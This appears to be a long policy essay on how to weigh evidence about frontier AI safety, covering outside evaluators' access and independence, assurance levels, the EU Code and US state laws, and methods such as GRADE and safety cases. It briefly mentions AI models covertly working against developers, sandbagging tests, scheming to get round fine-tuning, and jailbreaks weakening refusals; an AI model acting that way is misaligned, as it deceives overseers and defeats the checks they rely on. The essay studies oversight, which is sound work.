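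AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators wrote it, so it can't force a developer to provide anything. But the disclosures it requires can show how far an evaluation fell short. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

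SecureBio's test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, shows what evaluators can and can't do in such a short time. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran several sets of biology questions and tasks, and three experienced biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the model. The newer of two pre-release versions outscored every expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. That result is fairly solid, because a short testing period wouldn't inflate the model's score. SecureBio also found that rewording a question could weaken the model's refusals. But it did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. Someone who read only that SecureBio had assessed GPT-5.5 before release could easily assume that the assessment included systematic jailbreak testing.

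SecureBio also discloses its funding. It asks developers to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no payment for others. It has a grant connected with the OpenAI Foundation for work on early warning of disease outbreaks, and it says the grant will not influence what it publishes about OpenAI's models. Readers can't verify this promise, but they can check whether SecureBio's reports on OpenAI are noticeably less critical than its reports on other companies.

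### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit here is an outside assessment that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
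| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, safety cases, incident records and staff | Carelessness; favourable tests picked out from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
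| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company may be cheating, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

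The levels also differ in how independent the auditor has to be. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, people who move between the developer and the auditor must wait before working on an audit, and the auditor can't depend too heavily on one client. From AAL-3 upwards, the developer may not pay for its own audit. A consultancy paid by the developer would therefore fall short of AAL-3 even if it had access to every file.

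An accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. Developers have many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. If an auditor examines only the best-known product, a good result doesn't cover the models that may be more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore want higher levels of auditing to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They think auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

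In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Four days with Astra was well short of even AAL-1, which typically takes a few weeks.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

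In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company as "embedded evaluators", with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic has since made very different arrangements with Accenture, a consulting firm, and METR.

| | Accenture (through its AI business, Faculty) | METR |
|---|---|---|
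| Who chose it | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds |
| Other dealings with Anthropic | A joint business group since December 2025 | Free model access and computing |
| Access | Employee-like access promised, but still at an early stage in October | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems |
| Publication | More limited rights than METR's in October | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions |

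AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which may be a bigger problem than the direct payment. Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses, so a damaging safety report could hurt Accenture's own sales. According to NPR, the companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict.

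On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The letter doesn't rule out all payment by the developer, so Anthropic's fee to Accenture could meet its conditions, but the joint business group apparently does not.

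METR seems to meet all three conditions, but it has other ties to AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. METR has received access and computing from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so no single company controls all of it.

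These ties are a reason to read METR's favourable conclusions more carefully. They don't show that METR has softened anything, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports included criticisms that must have been unwelcome to the company. But METR also agreed with the company each time that the overall risk was low, and a sceptic could argue that a friendly assessor would likewise criticise the reasoning but accept the conclusion. Someone without METR's ties would need to see the same evidence to settle the question.

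#### Who controls the report

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

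Reuters reports that on 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. SecureBio is in the lowest tier for its current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The same organisation can therefore need Anthropic's approval to publish one assessment but not another.

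An assessor's right to publicly challenge a redaction is valuable even if the redacted text stays secret. If METR writes that Anthropic removed evidence that mattered to a conclusion, readers know not to treat the report as complete. A heavily redacted report could look the same as an unredacted one if METR had to keep quiet about redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses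 to confirm something, Apollo can report that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but even if OpenAI is, employees who believe the two men may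 tell evaluators less. It therefore matters whether an evaluator can interview staff in private.

### Does independence cost access and expertise?

The people best able to find flaws in advanced AI systems have often worked at the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the leading models. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies, and excluding all shareholders could leave too few competent auditors.

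Developers also have a legitimate reason to restrict access, because an evaluator could leak a trade secret or a model's weights. They may share more with people they know. METR could calculate how close Anthropic was to Anthropic's threshold for faster research only because the company had given METR private figures.

The case for strict independence is that assessors with close ties to a developer may not use their access well. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may avoid findings that could lead the developer to withdraw that access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Gujarat results support the case for strict independence, since the auditors there had all the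 access they needed to measure the pollution correctly.

The trade-off can be written as a formula. An assessor can fail to report a flaw either because it misses the flaw, with probability *m*, or because it finds the flaw and leaves it out of the report, with probability *s*:

chance of a clean report when there is a flaw = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a sound system a clean report 95% of the time.

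| Assessor | *m* | *s* | Likelihood ratio of a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, four days with the product | 0.80 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Some ties, deep access | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.16 |
| Strong ties, deep access | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

On these numbers, a clean report from the assessor with deep access is worth more unless that assessor would leave out at least 75% of the flaws it found. This is a reasonable argument for accepting METR's personal ties in return for what it can see. It is a weaker argument for accepting Accenture's business interests, because assessors without those interests could have the same access. Nobody has measured *s* for AI assessors. In Gujarat, the researchers had sent someone else to check, so they could find out how often auditors passed offenders.

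Some arrangements reduce the conflict between access and independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on an audit as specialists with a narrow task, while someone without shares in the company leads it and signs the findings. Reuters reports that a ban on evaluators working for two developers at once was under discussion. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would worsen the conflict by making each evaluator more dependent on one company.

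Technical methods can also help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes proposals for secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an auditor can run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. An enclave can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this is as important as protecting the model, because people can't fully trust a result if the developer could watch the test or train its model on the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system of this kind, but as of January only on small models not in commercial use. More simply, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on them.

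Illinois will introduce compulsory audits for large developers in 2028. Such audits would make it harder for a company to punish an assessor by refusing any further assessment, but the company could still choose a more agreeable assessor.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

An independent finding can be accurate and still lead to no change in the system. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler (Belfer Center, November 2026) looked for public evidence of what happened after such findings were published. They collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the findings as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers'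 own published standards.

They judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

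Companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of serious findings without saying so publicly. A company may have blocked a jailbreak in a routine filter update without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to the attack. It may have found the same problem itself and seen no reason to credit anyone else. Or it may have investigated, concluded that the finding was wrong, and told only the people who reported it. Companies also had at most about three months to respond publicly to the newest findings before the study came out. Deciding whether a response was proportionate also takes some judgement, so another team might have counted differently.

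From these figures alone, the share of significant findings that led to some action could be anywhere from about 14% to nearly 100%. Even the 14% may include safeguards that companies announced but that don't work. The study does show that outsiders usually can't confirm a fix from public documents. A hospital or government deciding whether to use a system with a reported flaw therefore has to assume the flaw is still there or test for it again.

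Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. A developer could do part of this voluntarily by publishing the date and a general description of each fix and letting the original tester try the attack again.

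## What do laws and company policies require of the evidence?

California has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026, but its law sets no standard for the tests used in those assessments. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, and Illinois will also require developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. The most detailed rules on testing are in a voluntary European code.

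### Which rules are in force

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and limit "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

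The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

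Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits don't apply until 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawyers' summaries differ on when developers must begin publishing reports on new models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028, while Wilson Sonsini lists only the framework and audit rules as starting in 2028.

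| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the EU can enforce the duties behind it | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Renewal | Report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions; framework review every 12 months | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | As in New York |
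| Triggers | Anything that materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | A new or "substantially modified" model | As in California | As in California |
| Standard for tests | Valid, reproducible and at least state of the art | None; the developer describes its approach | None; the developer describes its approach "in detail" | None; the developer describes its approach |
| Who tests or checks | The developer and independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders were involved | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

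These rules apply to the companies that train the largest models. The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that builds an advice service on someone else's model therefore has no duties under the act, and the developer's published evidence may be of little help in judging the system that patients use.

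### What the EU Code requires of tests

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is similar to the validity period that Barrett and colleagues found missing from DeepMind's safety case.

Developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, gives as examples further training, additional tools, more computing time, new uses, serious incidents and better methods of testing. The last two can make a result out of date even if the developer has changed nothing. If the developer is changing a model already on the market, it must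 finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

Even without such a trigger, developers must renew the report every six months for their most capable models. There are three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
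- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

The first exception is hard to reconcile with the evidence on ageing, because an unchanged model can still become more dangerous as users learn to use it more effectively. The developer would have to detect this through monitoring or the list of triggers. The six-month rule may also rarely apply to companies that release models quickly. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 within ten weeks, after which the older model might no longer count as one of the company's most capable.

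The tests must have internal validity (accuracy within the test setting), external validity (usefulness as a guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. Testers must put at least as much skill into elicitation as the relevant attackers would, match the tools and software that real users are expected to have, and minimise the risk of sandbagging. The report must include all results that matter for understanding the risk, including failures, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

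Developers must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that attackers may bypass. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin. A margin that looks generous could be far too small if the testers used a small token budget.

### Outside evaluators and similar models under the Code

The Code requires independent outside evaluations as well as the developer's own. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. They can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, although the Code doesn't specify how much paid work would make them financially dependent. They should get adequate access, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks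 and methods, while SecureBio had four days with Astra.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while so few people do this work, but a developer could also fail to find anyone because it offered poor terms.

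After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Testing after release could produce better evidence than a rushed test before launch, but only after the public has been exposed to the system.

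The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the developer must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk on which the developer wants to rely on the older evidence:

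- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make it materially riskier.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

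This exemption makes sense for a smaller, weaker version of a thoroughly tested model. It is riskier for a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals and an ability benchmark might not detect that. Only the third condition would exclude such a model, and it depends on differences the developer knows about. A developer that relies on the exemption should at least rerun its refusal tests.

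### What the American laws leave to developers

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new public report. That report is due by the time of release and must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A company could comply by disclosing that no outsiders were involved.

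The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could discourage a company from reporting "no dangerous abilities" after a twenty-minute test. But a company could comply by describing the same test accurately, even if the test shows very little.

A yearly review of the framework is slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows almost sixfold between reviews. Developers can update their frameworks sooner, but under SB 53 they set their own criteria for doing so.

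New York's law is somewhat stricter. It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a new state office can also add reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore require developers to publish the number of attempts or the hours of red-teaming without a new law.

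Illinois has the strictest rules on checking the evidence. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of the kind of models the company develops. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Whether a joint business group like Anthropic and Accenture's counts as a financial interest may depend on how the state interprets the phrase. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

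Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move towards independent verification, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the law's framework requirements. If a company's framework calls for one weak hacking test and the company runs it as described, the audit could be entirely favourable and still give readers little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

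### Company frameworks

A company's promise to retest can be legally binding in California, because SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can change its promise, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

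The leading companies handle retesting differently. Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds to cover models it develops between regular tests. Each of Anthropic's risk reports covers several months and several models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its own cybersecurity rating instead of carrying over its predecessor's.

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to outside review, but each can remove confidential material, and some of Anthropic's reviewers need its approval to publish. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes a promise of outside evaluation. The value of outside evaluation as evidence depends on who chooses the evaluators, how long they get and whether they can publish unfavourable findings.

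### A test case: new tools without new training

Suppose a large developer releases one of its most capable models in March 2028, when all these rules apply. In June, the developer lets the model browse the web and run code, but doesn't change the model's weights.

The EU Code lists additional tools as an example of a change that can undermine the original justification. If the effect is material, the developer must complete a new assessment and update its report before turning the tools on. It would also need outside evaluators again, unless the version with tools qualified as similarly safe, which is unlikely if the tools raise the model's scores on dangerous tasks. If the developer reasonably judges the effect too small to matter, it can turn the tools on in June. But its next six-monthly report would still be due in September, because the model's access to tools has changed.

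In California, the developer must publish a new report if the model is now "substantially modified". If the developer's framework counts major new tools as a substantial modification, the report is due by the time it turns them on. If the framework counts only further training, the developer could probably add the tools without a new report. New York and Illinois have the same trigger, but New York's office might have made further rules by then. In Illinois, an auditor could later check whether the developer had followed its framework, but audits are yearly, so that check might come many months after the tools reached the public.

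If a customer adds the tools instead, the Code still lists a material change in how people use the model as a reason to update the report. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to make the update after learning of the change, and the customer may already be using the tools. In New York, a customer that only builds on the model would have no duties of its own.

### The case for flexible wording

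Words like "material", "appropriate" and "substantially modified" let a developer with a weak case decide that it has done enough, but they also let a careful developer choose better tests than legislators could have named. If a law had required ExploitBench, companies would still have to run it even though Astra has saturated it. Requiring a retest after every change could also delay urgent fixes to a filter.

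The drafters expected these rules to need revision. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. Auditing also needs time to develop. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits only from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start in Illinois gives people time to build expertise.

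These are good reasons to be flexible about which tests developers run, but much weaker reasons to be flexible about what they disclose. Almost any test has a date, a tested configuration, a number of attempts and a grading method, and a law could require developers to publish these without dictating which tests they run. The Code already requires developers to report much of this information, but the full report goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

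## How can the grades be combined into one judgement?

Someone who has graded several results for age, relevance, reliability and independence still has to answer one question, such as whether to release the system. Giving each result marks for the four properties and averaging them can rank a useless result above a useful one. Medicine, engineering and AI offer better methods, but none yet gives a trustworthy probability that an advanced AI system is safe.

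### Why averaging fails

Averaging the grades can favour useless evidence. Suppose an outside laboratory ran a careful test last week, but on a different model from the one a hospital is about to buy. The test might score 10 out of 10 for age, reliability and independence but 0 for relevance, an average of 7.5. A four-month-old test of the right model might score 6 for everything. Yet the hospital learns nothing from the first test, because the other model would have passed just as often whether or not the hospital's model was safe.

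Multiplying the marks would avoid this, since a zero for relevance would make the whole score zero. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) suggests a formula of this kind for grading AI companies' policies for managing severe risks. But the marks and their weights would still be arbitrary. A low mark for independence should count heavily against a developer's claim that its product has no serious flaws, but hardly at all against an admission that the product has one.

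Results also shouldn't be averaged, because ten clean tests would outweigh one repeatable jailbreak that disproves the safety claim. Mukundan and colleagues point out that anyone who builds a composite score has to justify its components and their weights, because those choices determine what the score means.

### Four better methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
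| GRADE | A starting level and reasons to lower it | High, moderate, low or very low certainty | AI has no agreed starting levels |
| R-BED | A claim, a threshold and test results | Supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable | "Unresolved" covers both nearly proved and never tested |
| Likelihood ratios | Prior odds, and how probable the result is if the claim is true and if it is false | A probability | Most of the inputs are guesses |
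| Assurance 2.0 | Claims, evidence and objections | An argument with a list of remaining doubts | Nobody may think of the right objection |

Medical reviewers use GRADE to rate how certain they are about the effects of a treatment. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (for example, trials on a different kind of patient), imprecision, or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can sometimes raise it, for instance if the effect is very large. For AI evidence, reviewers would lower the rating for indirectness if a test was outdated or examined the wrong system. But they normally lower it by only one or two levels for each problem, so a test of the wrong system could still be rated "low" when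 it should be disregarded.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) adapts GRADE to a review of 2,289 studies of how AI systems divide up work. Descriptive findings started at high certainty. Claims that one approach performs better than another started at low certainty, partly because researchers had chosen their own points of comparison, and all ended at low or very low. These ratings may well be right, but they are too similar to help much in choosing between the claims.

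Srivastava's R-BED gives each claim a status instead of a score. "Supported" applies only to the versions, conditions and period tested, so a test of another system can't justify it. "Refuted" means acceptable evidence shows a violation. "Unresolved" means something crucial is missing, and "not applicable" needs a written justification.

Srivastava illustrates the statuses with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that the server blocks refunds above a set limit, with a failure rate of at most 10%. The team that built the agent forces 25 attempts to exceed the limit. None succeeds, but 25 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds a separate check on the server, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts. None succeeds, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6%, so the claim is now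 supported. Another claim is that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. The company has no evidence from real use for this claim, so it can't fully deploy the agent and instead runs a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests.

The statuses are easy to act on, but they discard a lot of information. A claim that needs 2,995 clean trials is unresolved whether it has 2,994 or none. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy all of R-BED's rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

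Likelihood ratios keep the information that statuses discard. A result that fails badly on any one of age, relevance, reliability or independence gets a ratio close to 1, however well it does on the other three. The ratios are difficult to use because somebody has to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing conventional safety cases struggle with new problems such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning. A team first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports a chain of claims. It then searches for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Finally, it records the remaining doubts and decides whether they are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby think no single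 measurement can capture confidence in such a case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

For example, a company might claim that it would take a dangerous system offline within a day, and support this with a successful drill. A defeater would be evidence that managers would ignore the procedure if a shutdown cost them money. Until someone resolves that doubt, the claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported, however good the evidence elsewhere in the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists defeaters in this way, including the objection that a model with little awareness of its situation could still do severe harm if its prompt supplied the relevant information.

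The people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its defeaters. AI can also now write much of the paperwork. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that such documents may look coherent even if nobody understands the argument.

### Putting numbers on a safety case

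In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to an Assurance 2.0 argument. They expanded a small part of a template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The claim in that part is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

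To estimate how likely various doubts were to prove justified, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, because they had neither the time nor the contacts to recruit people. The copies played 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. They went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

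On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The researchers then asked it about eight possible defeaters. It gave seven a 62% to 73% chance of holding up, including the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, the claim that models would scheme to get round fine-tuning. The estimates varied little when the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times.

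That consistency is useful if other people need to reproduce the estimates, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. General forecasting questions are also a poor test of whether a model can judge a cybersecurity argument.

Combining the estimates was just as hard. The seven-day claim rests on seven parts: three pieces of evidence, an assumption behind each one, and the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. To illustrate the calculation, the researchers gave the parts invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplied together, these give 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts come to 1.5, so confidence falls to zero. For 95% confidence in the whole claim, each part would have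 to be about 99.3% certain:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

This covers only a small part of the safety case, and the full argument would need even more certainty about each part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for predictions like whether executives would really shut down a profitable model.

The totals are low partly because of the arithmetic. Multiplication treats the parts as independent, but the same team and budget might handle detection and shutdown, so the two would tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplication also gives more thorough arguments lower totals, because each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, even if it only spells out an assumption the argument already made. An argument with several separate lines of evidence for the same claim could get a higher total.

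Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using the totals only for comparisons. In the example, settling the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling the one about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. A team with time to investigate one of them should probably start with detection, even if all three percentages are wrong. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise worthwhile, because producing the estimates can improve the safety case.

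### An invented evidence file

Suppose a developer released a new version of its AI assistant to paying customers 60 days ago and now wants to open it to everyone. It claims that the assistant gives usable dangerous help, such as working instructions for a weapon, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get it. It has four pieces of evidence:

- Last month the developer sent 3,000 harmful requests to the current version, each as a single message. An automated classifier judged every answer harmless.
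- Five months ago an outside red team spent 150 hours on the previous version. Its members read the answers themselves and got nothing usable. The developer has retrained the model since then.
- The current version gave no harmful answers on a public benchmark of 500 questions, which is three years old. The developer ran it with the same classifier.
- For 60 days the developer has used that classifier to monitor customers' conversations, and it has found no successful attempts.

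| Evidence | Age | Relevance | Reliability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's trials | Strong | Moderate: right version, but no long conversations | Moderate: many trials, but unknown classifier errors | Weak |
| Outside red team | Weak: attackers have had five months to find new methods | Weak: previous version | Moderate: skilled people, limited time | Moderate: outsiders, but the developer paid them |
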